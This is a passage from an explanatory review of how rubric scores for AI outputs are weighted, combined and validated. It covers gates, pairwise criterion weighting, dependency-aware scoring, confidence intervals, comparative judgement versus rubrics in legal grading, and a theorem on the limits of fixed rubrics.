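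People who build indices of national wellbeing face the same problem when they combine measures such as income and health. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) calls the plain mean fully compensatory, because a gain on one measure can always offset a loss on another at the same rate. The points formula is also fully compensatory until it reaches the clipping limits.

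The geometric mean, which the UN's Human Development Index uses, is partially compensatory. For three dimensions, it is the cube root of the product of the scores. Halving one score can be offset only by doubling another, so a very low score is hard to make up for, and a zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. If the grader had given B 0.1 for accuracy instead of 0, B's geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 0.33, while its plain mean would have risen only from 0.458 to 0.492. The geometric mean therefore suits dimensions with several levels better than yes-or-no ones.

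Taking the minimum prevents high scores from compensating for a low one, because the total can't exceed the lowest score. It also ignores all the other scores, so C's total would still be 0.375 if it were harder to read and scored only 0.5 for clarity. Requiring perfection on every dimension discards even more information, since it gives C, which is true but too short, the same result as B. A perfection requirement makes sense for a final decision on whether to send a reply unchanged, but it helps a developer little in telling whether a chatbot is improving.

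### When is a gate justified?

A gate is a criterion whose failure caps or cancels the whole score. The manager could use one for false promises and keep the points formula for everything else. If she set a cap of 0.4 for any reply that invents a right, no such reply could beat C, however complete and clear it was.

A gate makes sense for a fault that makes the output unusable regardless of its other merits, such as a wrong drug dose or the deletion of a file another team needs. The grader must also be able to detect the fault reliably. If it wrongly found an invented clause in answer A, A would fall to 0.5 under the 5-point penalty but to 0 under a gate that cancels the score. Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors alone should fail a script, so someone has to choose the gates before grading starts. The grader of the three Polish judgments never received the rule on disqualifying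 errors and gave all three high marks.

Gates can also work alongside partial credit. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test in which agents edit PowerPoint files, describes the rule in Mind2Web 2, a test of web research agents. An agent that fails any critical criterion scores zero for that part of the task; otherwise, its score is the average of the non-critical criteria. An agent that meets only the critical criteria therefore also scores zero.

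*PPT-Eval* avoids this with a softer rule:

score = max(0, critical − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical))

Here "critical" and "non-critical" are the average scores on the two kinds of criteria. Failing the non-critical criteria lowers the score by at most 0.3, so an agent that meets only the critical ones gets 0.7. Suppose the manager treats "invents nothing" and "no refund is due yet" as critical. C meets one of these two and two of the other three criteria, so it scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4, whereas the rule in Mind2Web 2 would give it 0.

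Another option is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the scores changed. Under a weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

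Grouping the same criteria removed the reward for naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. The researchers then rewrote each group as one description ending in a "failure clause", which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Deleting the key advice now lowered the score by 2.2 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test lowered it by 5.8, where the weighted sum had deducted nothing. A high score in one group could still offset a low score in another, but each rubric had only two to five groups.

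### Where do the weights come from?

Experts usually assign the weights, as HealthBench's doctors did. In ResearcherBench, AI researchers used weights from 1 for a desirable extra to 3 for a core finding. Wang and colleagues report that the experts behind LIFESEARCH chose values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. These numbers are judgements, and *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, states that its weighting formula is fixed but that the constants in it "were set by judgment".

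Some German examiners also keep a pool of points to award for overall impression. Nagl rejects this for model graders because nobody can check how the graders used the points. He would accept a small reserve, perhaps a tenth of the points, for merits such as a sound solution nobody foresaw, provided the grader gives a written reason.

If people have already scored some answers, we can use the total scores to estimate how much weight they give each criterion. Suppose two replies differ only in that one mentions the refund after a failed repair, and the manager gives that reply 10 points and the other 8. Mentioning the refund must be worth about 2 points to her. With many scored answers, linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce the totals.

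Rao and Callison-Burch used regression to estimate the criterion weights for RiceChem, the collection of university chemistry answers, which gives the assistants' verdicts and total marks but not the weights. The estimates were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four exam questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals. The fit was probably so good because the assistants had added up points. For marks based on general impression, regression would also pick up the markers' biases. Nagl wants examiners to review and approve any weights fitted to human scores, because new weights change the standard.

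### Asking a model which criteria matter more

Without experts or marked answers, the simplest choice is to weight all criteria equally. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, show how this can go wrong with two answers to a question about the capital of France. One says Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, heading and closing count equally, the wrong answer wins by two criteria to one.

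In Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), Yang and colleagues ask a model which criterion in each pair matters more for the request, so that it doesn't have to weigh the whole rubric at once. They ask about each pair in both orders and treat the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict.

Each preference becomes a fixed ratio, say 3. In the Paris example, correctness should then weigh three times as much as the heading and three times as much as the closing, which weigh the same as each other. The table of ratios is

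| | Correct | Heading | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Heading** | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Closing** | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 reproduce every ratio. With these weights, the right answer scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. A larger rubric may have no set of weights that fits every comparison. In that case, ICW uses the table's principal eigenvector, a compromise between all the comparisons that matches the exact weights when the comparisons are consistent. If the comparisons contradict each other too strongly, for example by ranking X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons provided.

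Yang and colleagues tested this on six sets of answer pairs with known human or reference preferences. The table shows how often the higher-scoring answer was the preferred one. Every column uses the same criteria and verdicts.

| Test | Equal weights | Model assigns all weights at once | Less weight for correlated criteria | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
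| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

ICW beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points, but it beat the best of seven alternatives on each test by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The researchers chose the ratio and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each test, which may have raised ICW's scores. They also removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether ICW can replace an expert's weights. They acknowledge that in fields such as medicine the model may not correctly identify which criteria matter most.

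ICW also needs many requests. A rubric with five criteria takes 20 comparisons and one with 20 criteria takes 380, though the shop could reuse the weights for every reply to the same question.

A criterion's actual influence on the combined score may also differ from its assigned weight. Some graders return a probability that each criterion is met instead of a yes or no. Suppose a grader typically gives an accuracy criterion 0.9 when it is met and 0.1 when it is not, but gives a clarity criterion 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the accuracy criterion then raises its score by 0.8, while meeting the clarity criterion raises its score by only 0.2, so accuracy counts four times as much even if their assigned weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the grader separates met from unmet criteria correctly.

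### Predicting each judge's rating

All these methods produce one set of weights for everyone. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) tried instead to predict how each human judge would rate a conversation overall. People differ in what they value and in how they use a scale, so one judge's 3 may mean the same as another's 4.

Their rubric had nine questions, each with answers from 1 to 4. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one asked how satisfied the user would be overall. GPT-3.5 answered each question in a separate request, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer, for a total of 36 probabilities per conversation.

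A small neural network then converted these numbers into a probability for each rating a particular judge might give. It had some parameters shared across all judges and others specific to each judge. Training first covered the answers to all nine questions, then focused on overall satisfaction. The final prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gave 10% to a 2, 60% to a 3 and 30% to a 4, the prediction was 3.2.

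For training, 24 professional annotators rated artificial conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, producing 741 sets of ratings. Thirteen of them later held and rated 223 real conversations, which served as the test set. The table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error on real conversations |
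|---|---|
| The average training rating every time | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5's own overall rating | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5's overall rating, adjusted to each judge | 0.78 |
| All nine questions, not adjusted to each judge | 0.60 |
| All nine questions, adjusted to each judge | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5's overall rating was worse than guessing the average, but its answers to the narrower questions were useful once the network had learned to combine them.

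The correlations look much weaker than these errors suggest. On the artificial conversations, the error was 0.40, compared with 0.82 for always guessing the average. If both figures cover the same pooled ratings, the correlation should be at least about 0.88, but the paper reports 0.40. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated it differently, perhaps separately for each judge. Until that is clear, it is less certain that the method can rank conversations than that it can roughly predict a judge's rating.

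When the network was also given the judge's actual answers to the eight narrower questions, the correlation on real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72. Much of the remaining error therefore came from GPT-3.5's marks on the separate dimensions. Its marks for conciseness and redundancy barely correlated with the judges'.

Researchers still build on the idea, although GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call LLM-Rubric the foundational work on scoring with a fixed set of dimensions. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, a more recent system, RULERS, uses 200 or more marked examples per dataset to learn to match human score distributions. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applies item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to make model judgements comparable across queries.

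The shop could use personal predictions to estimate how different customers would react to a reply, but they would be a poor way to decide whether a reply follows the policy, because the policy is the same for every customer.

### Criteria that depend on each other

A weighted sum counts each criterion regardless of how the output scores on the others. B therefore earns 2 points for clarity even though the terms it states are false, and stating false terms clearly may do more harm than stating them confusingly. The manager might want clarity to count only if the content is accurate.

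*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependency. When a prerequisite isn't met, another criterion earns less credit. If accuracy were a prerequisite for clarity, for instance, an inaccurate answer would earn less credit for being clear. An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical warning should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

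Their method, GEAR, has a language model map these dependencies for each rubric before grading. It then adjusts each criterion's score:

adjusted score = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here p is the grader's score for the criterion, q is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if that condition fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. If a criterion has several conditions, each gets its own bracket, and the brackets are multiplied together.

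Suppose accuracy is a strong prerequisite for clarity, and the grader scores B at 1 for clarity and 0.1 for accuracy. The adjusted clarity score is 1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28, so B earns 0.56 of the 2 points for clarity. If the grader were unsure about accuracy and gave it 0.5, B would keep 60% of its clarity credit.

The researchers compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with hard gates that used the same dependency map. They trained two small models with each rule, using the rubric scores as rewards, then tested them on health, writing and law. Averaged over the three tests, the model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 with the weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's 72.9% of the time, excluding ties.

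Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because they removed too much deserved credit when the grader's judgement was uncertain. On 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept about 65% of the credit for criteria whose conditions held, while hard gates kept only 23%. This is another reason to reserve gates for a few serious faults that the grader can detect reliably.

Lv and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, in which they wrote each condition into the wording of the criterion and went back to the weighted sum. This raised the average for the two models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The shop could get part of the benefit by changing "is easy to follow" to "states the policy's terms correctly and is easy to follow", but it would lose its separate mark for clarity.

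### Trees of criteria

Large rubrics often arrange their criteria as a tree. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate AI research papers, divides each replication into subtasks and divides those again. A grader judges the smallest ones, and the score for each larger task is the weighted average of its subtasks' scores.

If the shop gave completeness 50% of the score, accuracy 30% and clarity 20%, the three completeness criteria would share the 50% in the ratio 3:3:2. The criterion about a refund after a failed repair would count for 50% × 2/8 = 12.5%. Completeness would still count for 50% if that criterion were split into smaller questions. *MBABench-2.0* fixes the weight of each category so that a category doesn't gain importance just because someone wrote more criteria for it.

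Arranging the criteria in a tree makes their weights easier to control, but it may not improve the scores. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of combining the same verdicts on the same criteria. A plain weighted list picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time with one grader and 73.0% with another, while a tree did so 72.6% and 71.3% of the time. Giving less weight to correlated criteria in the list changed its results to 72.2% and 73.3%.

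This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' gains over equal weights, because the plain list already used importance ratings from 1 to 5. Together, the studies suggest that rough weights are worth having and that refining them further adds little. Both effects are small compared with the gains on RubricBench when models used human criteria instead of their own. Weights mattered far more in Sun and colleagues' system, but its criteria came from a general bank rather than from someone who had read the request.

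The tree helped graders interpret individual criteria. When Qian and colleagues showed the grader which larger dimensions a criterion belonged to, it identified the exact set of violated criteria 0.5 to 4.3 points more often. But letting the grader skip whole branches that looked fine at first glance made it less accurate.

### Details that can change a ranking

Overlapping criteria count the same merit more than once. If the manager added "the customer pays nothing for the repair" for another 3 points, all three replies would earn them, because they already say that the repair is free. C would rise from 0.5 to 8/13 (0.62) and B from 0 to 3/13 (0.23), though neither reply changed. Giving less weight to correlated criteria can reduce this effect, but correlation doesn't prove that two criteria measure the same thing. For example, mentioning the repair and mentioning the later refund may be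 correlated because good replies do both, but the customer needs both facts. It is safer to look for correlated criteria and have a person decide whether to merge them.

Of the 129 criteria in *MBABench-2.0*, 36 are conditional, meaning they don't apply to every task. When one doesn't apply, the scoring program removes its weight from the denominator, so the remaining criteria count for more. For instance, when a small spreadsheet has no constants worth naming, the weight of the criterion for a single date setting rises from 2.94% to 3.21%.

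Dropping a criterion that doesn't apply makes a fixed penalty weigh more, especially in a short rubric. If a customer's laptop has already been through a failed repair, the criterion "no refund is due yet" doesn't apply, and the maximum score on the shop's rubric falls from 10 to 7. The 5-point penalty then removes 71% of the maximum score instead of 50%. Where she can, the manager should also use the customer's situation to decide whether a criterion applies. If a criterion is dropped whenever a reply avoids the subject, a chatbot can raise its score by avoiding it.

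Scoring a criterion as zero when the grader can't assess it is strict for positive criteria but lenient for penalties. If the grader had no copy of the policy and couldn't tell whether Section 4.2 exists, a zero would remove B's penalty and raise its score from 0 to 0.5.

Clipping each reply's score can hide how bad the worst replies are. Suppose one chatbot gives perfect replies 60% of the time and confusing, false ones that score −0.5 the other 40%. Another always gives answers like C, which score 0.5. If clipping raises each −0.5 to 0, the first chatbot averages 0.6 and beats the second, but without clipping it averages only 0.4. An evaluator who wants serious faults to affect the average should clip only the final average, or not clip at all.

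The combined score also depends on whether the evaluator averages over tasks or over criteria. DRACO, a set of research tasks, has between 16 and 77 criteria per task, according to *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026). If a test had one 16-criterion task and one 77-criterion task, with all criteria weighted equally, the larger task would account for about 83% of the score when averaging over criteria, but half when averaging over tasks.

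| | Task with 16 criteria | Task with 77 criteria | Average of the two tasks | All 93 criteria pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 16 met | 31 met | 70% | 51% |
| Agent Y | 8 met | 62 met | 65% | 75% |

Which of two models scores higher can depend on whether every task or every criterion gets equal weight. *An Inspectable LLM Council* and LIFESEARCH both weight tasks equally. That is usually the better choice, because a task often has more criteria only because its rubric's author wrote more, not because it matters more to users.

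### How certain is the total?

A published average depends partly on which tasks happened to be in the test. The bootstrap estimates how much the average would vary with a different sample of tasks. For a test with 65 questions, a program draws 65 scores at random from the results, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It records the average and repeats this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these averages is a 95% confidence interval.

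When estimating a confidence interval by resampling, the program should draw whole tasks rather than single criteria. All the verdicts on one answer depend on the same text, so one misunderstanding can make the answer fail several criteria. ResearcherBench has 931 criteria but only 65 questions, so treating the criteria as independent results would usually make the interval too narrow.

Rao and Callison-Burch give such intervals for ResearcherBench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini DeepResearch scores 0.692 (0.640 to 0.741) and OpenAI DeepResearch scores 0.620 (0.569 to 0.670). The overlap between these intervals doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, because both agents answered the same questions, and a question that was hard for one was often hard for the other.

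A paired test takes this into account. For each question, a program randomly decides whether to swap the two agents' scores. It then recalculates the average difference across all questions. If it repeats this many times and seldom finds a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two agents were equally good, a difference of 0.072 or more in either direction would arise about 0.3% of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the difference was smaller, and one at least that large would arise 21.9% of the time.

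The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for the grader's systematic errors or doubt about the weights. The manager can check the weights by trying other reasonable values. In the returns example, any penalty for invented rights puts C ahead of B, so their order doesn't depend on the penalty being exactly 5 points.

Even a precise total can hide what is wrong with an answer. Answer A with the invented five-day limit on repairs scores 0.5, the same as C. The dimension scores show the difference:

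| Answer | Total | Completeness | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with an invented deadline | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |

If two chatbots regularly gave these answers, a developer would need to stop the first from inventing terms and get the second to say more. The manager might launch the second, C's chatbot, with a link to the full policy, but she would have good reason to hold back the first.

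## Do rubric scores agree with expert judgement and with results in use?

A precise total can still measure the wrong quality, so researchers compare rubric scores with outside evidence at four levels.

The best models now come close to trained annotators when judging single criteria. But a grader can judge every criterion as an expert would and still overrate the whole answer if the rubric leaves out what is wrong with it. Rankings of whole systems are often easier to get right. On one Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl reviews, a model grader's verdicts on single criteria matched experts' with a kappa of only .59, but the rank correlation for the tested models was .80. Researchers can also compare scores with later outcomes, such as whether a customer bought something. A ranking may fail to predict these outcomes even if all the experts endorse it.

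### Rubrics against comparative judgement

Comparative judgement ranks outputs by having judges repeatedly choose the better of two. It rests on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing alone.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested the method against rubrics on legal work. They needed answers of known quality, but measuring quality with either method would have favoured that method, so they used prompts to vary the quality instead. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and included work such as drafting an email to a client about what a company may do before a merger closes. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning,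 judgement and nuance.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one from each level, and either scored each with Harvey's expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. The lawyers alternated between methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Comparative judgement | Rubric |
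|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

With three levels, the rank correlation is 1 if the scores follow the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbours swap places and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0. The win rate expected by chance is 50%, and a tie between rubric scores counts as half a win.

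The first row reports pooled judgements and the second individual ones. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. Comparative judgement can therefore produce a nearly perfect ranking even when each lawyer is wrong about a third of the time.

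Pooling helped the rubrics much less. The average rubric scores put two levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on the pair. Averaging removes random errors, but it can't separate two levels with nearly the same expected rubric score.

The time advantage also depends on how many outputs need ranking. Three outputs take three scores or three comparisons. Six outputs make 15 possible pairs, so comparing them all would take about as long as scoring each output, and with more outputs it would take longer. Evaluators can save time by comparing only some of the pairs. The times also don't include the time spent writing the rubrics, which already existed.

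### Did the lawyers prefer quality or length?

The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a program that always picked the longer text would have been more accurate than every lawyer. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to rejudge 300 pairs. They left the excellent answer in each pair unchanged but replaced the weaker one with a longer version. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now preferred the longer, weaker answer more often than not.

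The researchers then estimated the influence of length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer by L points, that being shorter now hurt it by the same amount, and that its other advantages, Q, had not changed:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%.

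Some of the longer answers' advantage may be deserved, and rewriting answers to a target length may also change their quality. But if the model is right, lawyers would choose the excellent answer only about 57% of the time without a length advantage. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The same problem affects the results for model graders. All eight did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89.0% of the time in comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. It may have recognised quality better than the lawyers, or relied on length more consistently.

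### Did the rubrics measure what the researchers had varied?

The rubrics separated the levels poorly because answers at different levels got the same marks on most criteria. In criterion-by-criterion comparisons of lawyers' scores for an excellent and a good answer, about 76% were ties, 13% favoured the excellent answer and 11% the good one. The share of ties was almost the same when excellent answers were compared with intermediate ones.

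One plausible reason is that most of the criteria were about whether an answer covered certain points, and Claude covered many of them even when asked for intermediate work. Yang and colleagues checked five of the rubrics and found that 80% of the criteria concerned one of the six dimensions, but mainly completeness. Rubrics with more criteria on depth, judgement and nuance might have done better. The answers and lawyers' choices are public, so other researchers can test this.

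Penalties also disrupted the intended ranking when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. It gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for merits, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Longer answers may have given the grader more to penalise. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing them made little difference to the ranking based on the lawyers' scores.

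The average also combines litigation tasks, where the lawyers' rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the intended order, and transactional tasks, where the correlation was −0.09. With rubrics, the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results are another reason not to treat the intended order as the true order of quality.

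*JudgmentBench* therefore gives good evidence that comparisons recovered this particular order better than these rubrics did, but much weaker evidence that lawyers judge legal quality better without a rubric.

### The case for rubrics from law exams

Nagl calls comparative judgement the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for deciding which answer is better. He objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six dimensions together. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and a good rubric detects those differences. He also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

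Yang and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They generated answers that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others, and GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%). Lawyers didn't judge these answers, so it is unclear whether the result holds for people.

The most direct evidence for rubrics in Nagl's review comes from Cope and colleagues, who had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals. Its grades correlated with the professors' at .66 to .80, depending on the exam, when it had a bare prompt, and at .78 to .93 when it had the professors' own rubrics. GPT-5 did no better when it compared scripts in pairs using the rubric than when it marked them with the rubric, so the large gap in *JudgmentBench* does not always appear. A rubric that a professor writes for an exam probably captures more of what separates the students'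 answers.

But these correlations measure agreement with one professor, and professors disagree. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96. So even a grader that always found the true grade would correlate at only about .76 (√.58) with one professor.

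GPT-5 exceeded that when it used the rubrics. The professors in the newer study may have graded more consistently, or GPT-5 may have learned their personal priorities as well as the law from the rubrics. Matching a professor's priorities is useful for marking that professor's exam, but it is weaker evidence that the grades measure legal skill.

A model can look better than individual experts when researchers compare it with the experts' majority view. On a legal research benchmark, model graders agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of .71 to .73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at .64. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match, so the models weren't necessarily better than the attorneys. A majority vote can also remove a defensible minority view. In a study of Thai bar essays, the grading rules didn't cover one point, and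 three examiners split over it. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's.

Rubrics had less consistent effects on German law exams. Agreement between model and human grades was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. Without a sample solution or a grading scheme, agreement was .31 on criminal law and .58 on public law. With both, it rose to .60 and .91. The grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, but the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with human grades. The public-law result is based on only 16 scripts.

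Human graders also agreed more closely with a grading scheme. In a German mock exam, the spread between their grades was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a scheme and 2.94 with one. A reference solution can also tell a grader what the task requires. In another German test, a model received ten general criteria and a reference solution for each case, and its grades correlated at .76 with the average of three human graders. Open models given neither a solution nor a rubric had correlations near zero on criminal-law scripts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the particular task, whether in a rubric or a reference solution.

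Rubrics may add little when grading some kinds of work. In their benchmark of long outputs, Chen and colleagues tested whether model graders preferred the same pieces of creative writing as people did. For six graders, adding a rubric left agreement unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with agreement rising from 52.7% to 57.2%. Originality and emotional effect may be easier to recognise in a story than to specify in advance.

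### Do high scores predict results?

For a company that wants its chatbot to solve problems or sell products, agreement with experts is useful to the extent that it helps achieve those results. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents pay for help finding partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents from 1 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. Twenty-five of the conversations had led to a payment.

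| Dimension | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing, or knowing when to advance or pause | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about products and prices | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. The combined score correlated with payment at 0.27 to 0.29, depending on how the researchers handled missing marks, which was weaker than the correlation for either of the two best dimensions.

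An average can lose information in this way whenever it includes an irrelevant dimension. Suppose one dimension correlates with sales at 0.40, and a second varies just as much but is unrelated to both sales and the first. Their average correlates with sales at 0.40/√2, or about 0.28. However, the researchers in the matchmaking study didn't test whether the difference between the combined score and its best parts could be due to chance.

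They also tried new weights, chosen after a pilot study, that gave pacing 40% of the score and memory 0%. The correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.29 for the original weights and 0.23 for equal weights. That is still no better than scoring only whether the agent found out what the parent needed.

The pilot shows how mixing samples can mislead. It covered 14 conversations, some with human agents and some with an AI agent. The researchers took the human agents' conversations from completed sales and the AI agent's from long exchanges, whatever their outcome. The AI agent had higher average scores but made no sales, so higher scores seemed to go with fewer sales. When the researchers studied human agents alone, higher scores went with more sales.

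Even the larger study doesn't show that better pacing causes sales. Claude read whole conversations, so a parent who was already eager to buy could have made the agent's timing look good. The link with pacing became slightly stronger when Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of messages, but they couldn't control for how interested the parent was at the start. They describe the scores as associated with sales and don't claim to have predicted sales.

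The survey by Chen and colleagues cites this study as evidence that some dimensions correlate "strongly" with outcomes and that uninformative ones dilute them. But the correlations, 0.35 to 0.37, are moderate, and estimates from 60 conversations are imprecise. It is safer to conclude that a rubric's dimensions can differ widely in how closely they track a given outcome, which is a good reason to check each one separately.

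The choice of outcome needs as much thought as the choice of criteria. Accuracy about prices had little connection with sales in this sample, but a company that dropped it from the rubric could reward agents who mislead anxious parents. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, so a rubric that predicted verdicts perfectly might measure the strength of the cases more than the quality of the writing.

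### Does a theorem rule out fixed rubrics?

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that every fixed rubric fails for some possible goal. Suppose a rubric has criteria c₁ to cₙ, and let R be a goal, meaning the true value of each answer. For any finite set of criteria, there is a goal R that varies from answer to answer and yet satisfies

Cov(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ) = 0

for every choice of weights α. Cov, the covariance, is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. For this goal, the best prediction that any weighted sum can give is the same average value for every answer, so the rubric is useless.

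A small example shows why. Four answers have marks on two criteria, and 1 means yes.

| Answer | Polite | Short | Meets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the polite answers meet the goal, and so do half of the impolite ones. The same is true of short and long answers. Neither criterion is linearly correlated with the goal, so no weighting of the two helps. Adding a criterion can rule out this goal as a counterexample, but if there are enough different answers, there is always another goal that the longer list misses.

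The theorem has limited bearing on real rubrics. Its example uses an unusual goal, which favours answers that are either both polite and short or neither polite nor short. The proof shows that such goals exist, but not that customers, doctors or examiners have them. A rubric could track what its users want very well even if it misses many goals that nobody has.

It also applies only to weighted sums. A rule that gives a point when the two marks match would reproduce the goal in the table perfectly from the same two criteria, so gates and dependencies between criteria can succeed where a weighted sum fails.

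Gupta and colleagues say they don't intend their results to refute fixed criteria in complex real-world settings. Chen and colleagues go further in their survey and say that the probability that a fixed rubric matches the true goal approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The theorem can't support this, because it assigns no probabilities to goals.

The proof also doesn't show that writing a new rubric for each request would work, because each of those rubrics is a finite list too and the same proof applies to it. Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that a model can escape the problem by generating criteria to suit each request, but this depends on the model finding the right criteria, which models often failed to do on RubricBench. Gupta and colleagues' own system, which generates criteria this way, improved on the best earlier result of its kind by 2.1% on RewardBench, a set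 of answer pairs with known preferences. The case for task-specific criteria therefore depends on experiments such as the law exams.

### Combining rubrics and comparisons

Comparative judgement ranks answers but doesn't establish whether any of them is good enough, because one of each pair is chosen even if both are unacceptable. If the shop's manager compared answers B and C from the returns example and chose C, she would still not know that C leaves out the refund after a failed repair.

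A script's rank also depends on the other scripts in the group. The same script might come third one year and tenth the next. Nagl argues that this makes comparisons alone unsuitable for exams, where a pass should mean the same for every group and German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Examiners could perhaps keep the standard constant by including scripts of known quality, such as one that only just passes. But nobody has yet tested comparisons that use such anchors and also give a reason for each criterion.

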